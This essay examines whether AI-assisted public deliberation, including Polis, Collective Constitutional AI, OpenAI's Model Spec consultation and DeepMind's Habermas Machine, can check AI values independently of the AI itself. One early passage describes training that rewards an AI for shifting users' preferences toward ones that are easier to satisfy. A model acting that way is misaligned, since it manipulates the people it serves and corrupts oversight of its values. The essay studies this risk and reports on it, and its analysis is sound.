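# Can AI-assisted public deliberation independently check the values of AI systems?

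## What an independent check on AI values would be

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have values in the practical sense that they favor some answers over others, refuse some requests, and treat some positions as reasonable and others as extreme. These tendencies come largely from people. A model first learns from text that people wrote, and its developer then trains it further on human judgments. Often the developer asks people which of two answers they prefer and adjusts the model toward the preferred kind, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) divides alignment, the work of giving AI systems the right aims, into a technical side, which concerns how to get values into a model, and a normative side, which concerns which values those should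 be. The people who live with a model seem to be the natural judges of the normative side. If they approve of how it behaves, that seems to be evidence that its values are good.

However, these people also form judgments while using models. They ask chatbots to explain policies, weigh arguments and even suggest how to vote. They may then approve of something in a model that they took from it. Their approval is weaker evidence than it looks if it rests on AI-shaped values, which are values that people hold or express partly because of their contact with AI systems.

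A panel's approval is weaker evidence that a model has good values if the panel may have absorbed the model's outlook. Suppose a panel of citizens would approve of a model with good values 90 percent of the time and a model with bad values 30 percent of the time. Approval is then three times as likely for the good model as for the bad one. Now suppose that half the time the panel has absorbed the model's outlook and approves of it whatever its values are. The panel will approve of the good model 95 percent of the time and the bad one 65 percent of the time, so approval is only about one and a half times as likely for the good model. Rejection is equally strong evidence in both cases, because the panel rejects the bad model seven times as often as the good one, but in the second case it rejects the bad model only 35 percent of the time instead of 70.

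*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) presents a mathematical model of the feedback loop between AI and its users, in which one AI system and a number of users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes private, noisy observations and also listens to the AI, which learns from what the users believe. The users treat the AI as an outside source, but its answers partly reflect their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, and N − 1 the number of users. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone's beliefs converge on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes confident of something false. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are slightly above 0.1.

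The result is about a quantity with a true value, but whether moral questions have true answers is disputed. Qiu and colleagues also identify forces that work against the effect, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion. Still, the mechanism can operate without a dishonest model or a gullible public, as long as each side mistakes its own views, repeated by the other, for an independent opinion. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different simulation, in which growing reliance on AI can tip people and models together into a state with little diversity of ideas.

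Training can make this problem worse, because a method that rewards a system for satisfying people's preferences may also reward it for shifting those preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. Existing alignment methods assume that preferences stay fixed, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), but interaction with AI can change them.

An independent check on an AI's values would be a way of judging those values that does not rely on them.

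### Why citizens chosen by lot look like a remedy

One candidate is the mini-public, a group of citizens who meet to consider an issue and are usually chosen by lot to mirror the population. Choosing by lot keeps developers and enthusiasts from deciding who takes part. Members also get time, information and discussion with people who disagree with them, none of which a user has when clicking on the better of two AI answers.

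Deliberation also addresses the double counting, because people who give reasons show where their views came from. A listener learns something new from "I think so because my mother's care home did this" and can discount "that's what the chatbot told me." In the model of Qiu and colleagues, users never talk to one another, and they see only the AI's conclusions, never the observations behind them. Letting those users exchange conclusions without reasons would not help, because they could echo each other as easily as they echo the AI.

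*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives three further grounds for treating deliberation as a legitimate way to change minds. People can accept the procedure without first agreeing on which way opinion should move. Participants meet facts and opposing views they would otherwise have missed. They also change their minds mainly because they recognize reasons they endorse. The study therefore uses past deliberations as a benchmark for AI influence. It measured how 4,088 Americans' views on 65 policy proposals changed after they talked to one of six chatbots, then compared these changes with those of earlier participants who had deliberated on the same proposals. The two groups' views tended to shift in the same direction, but only deliberation narrowed the spread of opinion.

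That is close to a working example of an outside check. The deliberations took place between 2019 and 2023, the earliest of them before chatbots were in wide use. Hewitt and colleagues expect that many of the questions will soon need fresh data. The check's weak point is that this data will come from people who use chatbots.

Three kinds of process recur in proposals for public judgment on AI. They differ in what participants do and in what the process produces.

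A citizens' assembly, which some organizers call a jury or panel, is a mini-public that learns, deliberates and writes recommendations, often over several weekends. Public authorities have used the format more than 600 times, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute, including on charged subjects such as abortion and same-sex marriage. In November 2026, a European Citizens' Panel of about 150 people, drawn at random from all 27 European Union member states, finished three months of work on democratic resilience. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* reports that the panel made 23 recommendations and that artificial intelligence was among its main topics.

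A deliberative poll measures how opinions in a random sample change after people learn about an issue and discuss it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the steps: a baseline survey, balanced briefing materials, small-group discussions with trained moderators, questions from the groups to competing experts, and then the original survey again. The change between the two surveys represents what the public would conclude if it had the chance to think the issue through. This change can be large. In a 2011 South Korean poll, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 percent.

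The method was later applied to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about agents in groups, on a platform that Stanford calls AI-assisted. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them for medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the user had to approve an action before it went through. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them rather than guessing from location or language data.

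A consensus tool, such as Polis, is software that requires no meeting. Participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software uses the votes to find statements on which differing groups agree. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to have about 1,000 people draft principles for an AI system, according to Tech Policy Press. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting "constitution", a written list of principles that guides training. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), that model performed as well as one trained on the company's own list, or even better. This is the only one of the three examples in which public judgment went directly into a model's training.

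### What a language model does in the process

All three processes produce more words than people can easily handle. A few hundred participants in small groups talk for many hours, and an open online consultation can bring in thousands of comments. Language models offer a cheap way to handle this volume and can be used at every stage.

Before a discussion, a model can prepare briefings by condensing expert reports or putting them into plainer language. During the discussion, it can recap what the group has covered, prompt quiet members or put questions to the rest. It can also rewrite contributions before others see them, to make them clearer, more polite or easier to translate. Afterwards, it can summarize thousands of comments as a handful of themes and draft the text that people vote on.

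An AI mediator is a language model that acts as an intermediary between deliberators by summarizing, rewriting or drafting what they consider. An AI facilitator is a language model that takes part in a live discussion by recapping, prompting or asking questions. These processes often aim to produce a group statement, a text meant to express what the deliberators have in common.

A model that drafts statements for a deliberation can also help choose among them. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes systems in which a model writes several candidate statements, uses each person's earlier answers to predict how that person would rate every candidate, and selects one based on those predictions.

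Older methods are not neutral either. Revel and Pénigaud stress that every way of representing a collective will rests on design choices. Ordinary polling relies on the assumption that a small sample can stand for everyone, and Polis relies on the assumption that a statement represents the group if people who otherwise differ endorse it. Human experts choose what goes into a briefing, and human note-takers leave things out. A check can rest on such choices, even bad ones, and still be independent, as long as they do not come from the AI whose values are being checked. A human moderator with strong opinions may distort a deliberation, but not systematically in the AI's favor unless AI shaped those opinions.

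### Three things that must be independent

A deliberation's independence from AI can refer to the views participants bring to it, the channel that carries those views to others, or the final text. Any one of these can depend on AI while the other two do not.

An assembly's verdict on an AI can depend on that AI even when the deliberation doesn't use any, because the AI may have shaped the members' starting views. For example, an assembly might ban all devices, use human moderators and paper notes, and have its members write the text themselves. But if the members had spent the past year putting their questions to chatbots that always answered moral questions by listing considerations on both sides and declining to choose, many would arrive convinced that this is what a fair answer looks like. When asked whether the chatbot is fair, they would say yes.

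Such influence can be unintended. In the last week of Japan's general election of February 2026, researchers asked five AI models which party various voter profiles should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party for profiles with left-leaning positions, which the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) attributes to the sources the models could reach. A briefing prepared by a model is another such influence, since it shapes what members think before discussion begins. Organizers can at least record how much their participants use AI, as Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) did in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, a report on an earlier Stanford deliberation about chatbots.

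The channel is everything between what one person says and what another receives, including recaps, rewritten contributions and summaries. Suppose 5,000 people who have never used a chatbot comment on whether AI systems should refuse medical questions. Many worry about dangerous advice. A smaller number write that they can't afford a doctor and have nowhere else to ask. A model trained to be cautious summarizes the comments, describing the worry at length and reducing the rest to a phrase about "access". An assembly then reads the summary, reasons well about what it says, and recommends stricter refusals in its own words.

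A model could still shape the result if it wrote only the final text, even if people started from their own views and heard each other in full. Suppose the members agree that a chatbot should be honest about politics. The model could write that the chatbot should present the main positions evenly, or that it should state plainly when one side has its facts wrong. Either text might win a large majority if it were the only one on the ballot, but the two would produce very different chatbots. The model decides which one the members see, and a high vote for either will look like the will of the group.

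Two other properties are easy to confuse with these. One is independence from institutions. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) call for a citizens' assembly that answers neither to AI companies nor to national governments, but such an assembly could still work from summaries by those companies' models. The other is the power to change anything, which even a fully independent verdict may lack. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes alignment from collective control, which also depends on who takes part at which stage, which design decisions are open to the public, and how public input turns into influence.

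### Where opinion divides

There are four competing views on whether an AI-assisted deliberation can serve as such a check. The first is that public deliberation should help set the values of AI systems, because neither companies' decisions nor their users' clicks are a legitimate basis for those values. The second is that an AI mediator can convey people's views accurately and let far more of them take part. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI can lower the barriers to deliberation without replacing human choice with machine judgment. The third is that the check becomes circular once AI has shaped both the participants and the process. The fourth, which draws on the political philosopher Cristina Lafont, is that AI mediation is a shortcut to political decisions that bypasses the reasoning of the citizens bound by them.

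Supporters of the first two views can accept much of the third and still think the damage small or repairable, so much of the dispute is factual. The factual questions are whether AI facilitators change what groups decide, whether models' political and moral leanings affect summaries, whether a rewritten contribution still expresses what its author meant, and whether the author still holds the same view afterwards. The fourth view raises a question that accuracy alone cannot settle, namely whether people who vote for a machine-written text have reasoned their way to it together or merely found it acceptable.

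## The case for letting public deliberation set AI values

At present, the company that builds an AI system mostly decides what it should refuse, which topics it should treat as contested and how frank it should be. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on the company's attempt to consult the public, opens with the view that "no single person or institution should define" ideal AI behavior for everyone. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which reports on the 2023 experiment at Anthropic, likewise states that developers "should not be the sole deciders" of how their models behave.

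Part of their case is about fairness. People disagree about morality, and a developer can't end the disagreement by finding the true moral theory and programming it in. Huang and colleagues follow the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should instead look for principles that people widely regard as fair. One way to find them is to use a procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, since people may accept its results even if they dislike some of the principles. Another argument is practical: the people a system harms are well placed to recognize the harm.

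Another argument is that AI systems can have power over people who did not choose to use them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) argues that the moral case for democratic control is stronger when a decision affects third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. The default behavior of a popular chatbot seems to meet these conditions. For example, if a teacher grades essays with a chatbot, a student's grade depends on the chatbot's standards for a good argument, even though the student had no say in those standards.

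This also partly answers the objection that people should simply pick the AI they like. Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals should make most choices about how they use AI, but point out that switching is hard, especially when a system comes built into a device or service. Others object that regulating AI is a job for governments. Ovadya and colleagues reply that governments act slowly, that AI crosses borders and that some governments are undemocratic. These are good reasons not to rely on governments alone, but weaker reasons to trust a company's own consultation, because the company picks the question.

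Finally, written principles are easier to argue about than ratings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* contrasts a constitution, which anyone can read and debate, with the opaque choices of the crowdworkers who compare answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### How Polis finds agreement

Anthropic's experiment used Polis, so its findings about the public's values depend on how Polis works. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Polis*. Organizers post a question, often with a few "seed" statements so the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. Anyone who thinks a view is missing can add a statement for others to vote on. The designers left out replies to make it harder for individuals to take a conversation off topic.

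The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, counting agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It also drops people who voted fewer than seven times. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike appear close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into two to five groups, using the number that gives the clearest separation.

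Polis then estimates, for each group g and statement c, the probability that a member of the group agrees with the statement:

P(g, c) = (1 + A) / (2 + N)

Here A is the number of agree votes from the group and N is the number of all its votes on the statement, including passes. The added 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and keep the first few votes from producing extreme values. The consensus score is the product of these probabilities over all groups. With two groups, this is:

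C(c) = P(g₁, c) × P(g₂, c)

Suppose a conversation about chatbots has split into groups of 98 and 18 people, and everyone votes on two statements. Everyone in the large group agrees with the first statement, but only one person in the small group does. The estimates are 99/100 and 2/20, so the score is about 0.10. In the large group, 74 people agree with the second statement, as do 14 in the small group. Its estimates are 75/100 and 15/20, so its score is about 0.56. The first statement has more support overall, 85 percent against 76, but the second scores more than five times as high.

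Polis is meant to let even one small group keep a statement from scoring high if the group is united against it, according to *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis. The explanation also warns that scores can vary a lot depending on how the software draws the groups. A minority that the software doesn't identify as a group doesn't get this protection. For example, if people with disabilities made up a tenth of each of two groups and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score about 0.81.

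The best-known use of Polis was a 2015 consultation in Taiwan on whether and how Uber should operate there. Close to 2,000 people took part, and moderators cut nearly 200 comments to 98. Participants split into pro-Uber and anti-Uber groups, but both favored fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers. Small and colleagues found that agreement could depend on wording. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi service could improve.

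The original Polis has a large advantage as an independent check because it does no language processing. Its algorithm works only from votes and would run the same way if people were voting on pictures. An AI system's moral outlook therefore cannot influence the scoring, although human moderators can still introduce bias, and Small and colleagues admit that the platform relies on benevolent ones. Polis's developers have since experimented with language models, for example to summarize conversations, and *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) discusses the risks.

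Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam, has complained that Polis ignores what statements mean. The association tried Polis once and gave it up. In an email quoted in *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), de la Rive Box wrote that "there were no substantive connections between the statements", yet Polis had identified consensus. De la Rive Box believes people can reach consensus only through physical discussion. Connor, an anthropologist, argues more broadly that the developers of Polis have turned consensus from something people achieve by talking into a pattern that a computer finds, and that adding language models would produce "illusions of consensus".

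Connor looked for similar public criticism and found none, so the Dutch case is little evidence of how often users are disappointed. But the point about what a high score means doesn't depend on a large sample. A high score shows that members of each group separately approved of the same sentence, though they may have had opposite reasons. It doesn't show whether two popular sentences can be followed together, which matters a good deal when the sentences are to become rules for an AI system.

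### Collective Constitutional AI

The 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used statements from Polis to train a model. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, but the team could not balance the sample by race with the company's tools. Participants also had to have read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. Most Americans had at least heard of ChatGPT by then. The same filter today would select many regular chatbot users.

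The team wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made no material difference among so many statements.

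Some of the moderators' decisions depended on what a constitution could make the model do. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Removing it was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023 but would be harder to defend for an agent that can send email.

The team then took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff at a consensus score of 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement with equal support in both needed about 85 percent in each. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is weaker here because a large, united minority can block a statement, but it still holds for minorities that are small or spread across both groups.

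Staff did the rest of the editing by hand. Two people independently split the statements into separate ideas, and three people merged the ideas that overlapped. The team also reworded each idea as an instruction for training, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Statistical software sorted the voters into groups, but Huang and colleagues do not describe using a language model at any step up to this point.

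The resulting list shared roughly half its concepts with the company's. Anthropic had drawn on published sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public's principles seem to have been mostly the participants' own. The participants put more weight on objectivity and presenting all sides of an issue, and more often described behavior to encourage than behavior to avoid. They also asked for answers that are easy to understand and suit people with disabilities, which the company's list did not specifically cover. This last difference supports the argument that a wider public notices things a small team of developers misses.

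Participants mostly agreed. For the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public participation could cross partisan lines. The agreement may also reflect how general the statements were, since few people would vote against respect or honesty. Huang and colleagues note that people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

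At the training stage, the team used Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which a language model writes pairs of responses to a prompt and a model also judges which response better fits a principle from the constitution. Training then makes the system more likely to give the preferred kind of response. The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's, and kept everything else the same, including the original training text, the human feedback on helpfulness and the prompts.

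This division of labor limited how much the public decided. Participants asked for responses that are "as unbiased and objective as possible", but a model judged which responses met that description. If the model already treated certain positions as unbiased, a new constitution might not change that.

The two models were about equally capable. On a test of general knowledge and language understanding, the public's model scored 72.3 percent and the company's scored 72.4 percent. On grade-school math, the public's model scored 85.6 percent and the company's scored 85.2 percent. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. They rated the company's model slightly more harmless, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

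The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test that measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the principles about accessibility.

The results on political opinion are harder to interpret. Neither model was closer than the other to liberals or conservatives, but the public's model matched the opinions of every political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, even though its constitution came from a representative sample of Americans. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. It was more willing than the company's model to answer questions of fact. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the company's model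 refused to answer. Both tendencies may come from the emphasis on objectivity, and the weaker match may reflect the participants' wish for a chatbot that keeps out of politics.

The experiment is good evidence that public input can change how a model behaves with almost no loss of ability. The evidence that the model does what the public asked is weaker. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well it followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such a model follows any specific principle. The participants saw no examples of model behavior while voting, and the raters who compared the finished models came from a separate pool. The process also gave every principle equal weight and left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

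### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

OpenAI asked the public about specific cases rather than general principles. Its Model Spec defines how the company wants its models to behave, and the version announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) already drew on pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. In August 2025, the company published the results of a fuller process.

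About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, but they could write in their native language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which the best behavior was a matter of judgment. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their ranking.

OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses according to the company's rules, the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, with high agreement on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

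The 80 percent figure measures agreement with a model's reading of the Spec, which may differ from what the Spec says. OpenAI says the rules leave room for interpretation, that a different model might rank the responses differently, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this one. If the model settled unclear cases the way people tend to like, the Spec would look closer to public opinion than it is.

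Language models did much of the other work too. They generated the responses that people ranked. In one version of the process, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and used the ranker to test whether the changes improved agreement. In the other version, a researcher read the feedback and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. Only the researcher's version found that people would want the AI to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

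OpenAI then decided what to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may produce political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants had also given substantial support to more tailored political content, but OpenAI kept its restrictions because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults, which participants had also supported.

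OpenAI's caution was reasonable, because its participants ranked responses to one prompt at a time and did not have to consider what would happen if millions of people received tailored propaganda. This is also the best argument for letting participants deliberate, since people who had heard about that risk might have answered differently.

### Forums in which participants talk to one another

Participants in Anthropic's process did not discuss anything with each other, and neither did participants in OpenAI's. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion could have produced a more considered public voice, and OpenAI says that deeper methods need more time for deliberation. The two processes that changed a model or its rules are therefore evidence for public input, but only indirect evidence for public deliberation.

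The deliberative polls that Stanford has run with AI companies come closer to the ideal. In the November 2025 forum on AI agents, for example, participants became more open to agents for medical and financial tasks if the user had to approve each action first. Designers can use a conditional answer like this more easily than a vote for "safety".

Participants in such forums have no right to have their conclusions adopted. Ovadya and colleagues say that Meta's Community Forums on AI, which Stanford helped run, inform the company's policies and product decisions but do not determine them.

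### How much authority the public had

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for measuring how much power an organization has handed to a democratic process. They modeled it partly on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing: the organization decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the organization, which chooses the question and interprets the answer |
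| L2 | Produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the organization amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
| L3 | Produces a binding decision, within the limits of what is feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition occurs, and binds |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes |

They put Meta's forums at L1 and say that Collective Constitutional AI arguably belongs there too. Most of its principles went only into a research model, but Anthropic later used one clause to train a model it released. OpenAI's process also fits L1, since the company chose the prompts, interpreted the rankings and made the final decision through internal review.

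Moving up a level would have depended mostly on Anthropic's willingness to bind itself and would not have required much new technology. Ovadya and colleagues say that Anthropic's process could have counted as L2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the public's statements. A binding commitment to adopt the result would have made it L3.

More power is not always better, in their view, because a high level can lock an organization into a poorly made decision. They therefore assess the quality of a process separately, including whether participants represent the population, know the issue and have time to deliberate. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reaches L4 because its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but it was not designed to represent the public. Revel and Pénigaud go further and warn against binding decisions by AI-assisted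 methods in particular. They argue that a group has no single will for a method to discover, so the results should indicate a direction and leave the choice of how to pursue it to politics.

A check on AI values can do some good even at L1, as long as outsiders can see where the company and the public disagree. Ovadya and colleagues list this as a benefit of democratic processes. Readers of OpenAI's report can learn that the public wanted something the company refused, and they can examine the published data. But a company that picks the questions can avoid the ones most likely to embarrass it.

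Several proposals from 2026, including Landemore and Tang's call for an independent citizens' assembly, would take that choice away from companies. Introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) notes that demand for AI regulation has surged, but polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals. An outside assembly could choose harder questions and study them for longer. But it would not move any company up the scale by itself, because a company could ignore the assembly's verdict until a government or the company's own commitments gave it some force.

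Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants to make local assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and it scheduled workshops for September to design a toolkit for communities to hold their own assemblies. These assemblies could raise problems that no developer had thought to ask about, although whoever writes the toolkit will have some influence over what they discuss.

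## The case that an AI mediator can carry people's views faithfully

Thorough public consultation can come too late for many of the people it concerns. In the early 2000s, critics in the United States asked whether the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair to older patients and other groups. Rounds of public deliberation produced a ten-variable formula that doctors and patients widely praised, but the process took 20 years. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) begin *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* with this case and ask whether AI could make such consultation faster. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

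They describe the obstacle as a trilemma, an idea from James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed deliberative polling. He argued that participation, equality and deliberation are hard to achieve together. A national vote lets everyone take part and counts each vote equally, but nobody has to think about the issue first. An online forum lets anyone join and argue, but organized interests can dominate it. A deliberative poll gives its members an equal voice and time to think, but is hard to extend beyond a small sample.

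The DeepMind team hopes that AI can ease this trade-off by taking over the mediator's work, which limits the size of a deliberation. A human mediator can read five opinions and write a text that represents them fairly, but can't do the same for a thousand. Christopher Summerfield, a co-author of the research, told the Taipei Times (2024) that such a tool could give political leaders a better sense of what people think. In his view, surveys offer limited insight, and citizens' assemblies are often expensive, hard to organize and small.

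Speed and size are of little use to a check on AI values if the mediator misrepresents people's views. To prevent this, the team mainly relies on the members' preferences, first predicted and then actual, to choose the group statement from many possible texts.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The team named its system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher whose theory of democracy centers on agreement through the exchange of reasons. The system consists of two versions of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla that the team trained further. A generative model writes possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how much each member of the group would like them.

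The process starts with a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately writes a short opinion with reasons. The generative model uses all the opinions to write many candidate statements. *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer of the research, describes a version that writes 16. The reward model then scores each pairing of a member's opinion with a candidate statement. Once every pair has a score, the system turns each member's scores into a ranking and holds a simulated election.

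According to the explainer, the system repeats this to obtain four finalists, which the members rank themselves. Each member then writes a critique of the top-ranked statement. The generative model uses the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to write revised candidates, and the selection runs again. Finally, the members choose between the first winner and the revised one. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

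The reward model learned from the rankings of earlier participants. Its training relies on a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If statements A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a member prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

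A small election shows what happens next. Suppose three members are discussing the voting age, and the generative model has written three statements. Statement A would lower the age to 16 for all elections. Statement B would lower it for local elections only. Statement C would keep it at 18 and improve civic education. The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
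|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | C | B | A |
| Cleo | B | A | C |

Counting first choices would produce a three-way tie. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, compares the statements in pairs instead. Ben and Cleo prefer B to A, so B beats A by 2 to 1. Ana and Cleo prefer B to C, so B also beats C by 2 to 1. B wins because it beats both other statements.

Majorities can also form a circle. In a group of nine, four people might rank the statements A, B, C, two might rank them B, C, A, and three might rank them C, A, B. A then beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, and a chain's strength is the winner's vote count in its narrowest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead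 of B, because A's direct victory over B has a strength of 7 and the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 5.

According to the explainer, the team chose this method partly because it resists strategic voting and partly because near-copies of a statement don't affect the result. A language model writes the 16 candidates, so several may differ by only a few words. If people voted only for their favorite, near-copies of a popular statement would split its support.

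The simulated election is also the main difference between the system and an ordinary chatbot asked for a compromise. When the team removed parts of the system to test their effects, the predicted rankings and the vote count contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. As a further safeguard, members cast real votes and can correct a bad prediction by choosing another finalist, but they can't choose a statement that the simulated election has already discarded.

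### The 2022 predecessor

DeepMind had tested the basic idea with an earlier system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them in small groups. They wrote 152 questions on public issues and had a language model write thousands more like them. After they removed questions likely to attract extremist or discriminatory answers, 2,922 remained.

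This system also wrote 16 candidates and predicted each member's agreement with them, but it combined the predictions differently. It used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

W = [average of u^(1 − α)]^(1 / (1 − α))

Here u is a member's predicted agreement, and α sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. When α is 0, W is the average. As α grows, W approaches the agreement of the least satisfied member, which reflects the philosopher John Rawls's concern for whoever is worst off. Suppose one statement has predicted agreement of 7, 6 and 2 among three members, and another has 5, 5 and 4. The first has the higher average, 5 to about 4.7, but the second ranks higher under the Rawlsian rule because its lowest score is 4 rather than 2.

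The choice of formula made no reliable difference to the average or lowest agreement in a group. A designer's theory of fairness may therefore matter less than which candidate statements the model writes. The later system moved to rankings because adding up scores assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and it rewards those who exaggerate.

In 41 percent of rounds on questions that divided a group, the system produced at least one statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. When participants rated the system's statements alongside the other members' opinions, they rated their favorite statement above their favorite opinion 65 percent of the time. That comparison favored the system, because members had written their opinions to state their own views, not to find agreement.

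Bakker and colleagues also tested directly whether the statements carried the members' particular views, because a model could win approval by writing pleasant generalities that suit almost anyone. In some rounds, the researchers secretly gave the model only three or four of the five opinions. Members whose opinions were withheld agreed less with the resulting statements, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. They rated the quality of the writing about the same as everyone else did, so style alone did not explain the gap.

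The experiment is good evidence that each opinion affects the text, but weaker evidence that the text represents each opinion without distortion. If the model had softened every opinion in the same direction, members whose opinions it used could still have agreed with the text more than members whose opinions it left out. A high rating also doesn't show how many other statements the group would have accepted just as readily.

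### The 2024 experiments

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) tested the full Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The questions were again about British public life, such as whether to privatize the National Health Service.

One experiment compared an AI mediator with human ones. The researchers picked one participant at random from each group of six to mediate, none of them a professional mediator, according to Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions*. The other members read a statement from the human and one from the AI, without hearing one another's arguments in person. They preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent, and the preference persisted when the researchers controlled for length.

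Participants also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. However, the human mediators were at a disadvantage because they couldn't revise their statements in response to critiques, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine would outperform an experienced mediator who could. According to the explainer, the human mediators increased agreement within their groups about as much as the machine did.

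The machine seems to have written somewhat better statements than amateurs, in seconds instead of minutes. Tessler and colleagues consider speed, fairness and the potential to serve large groups more important than any superhuman skill at mediation.

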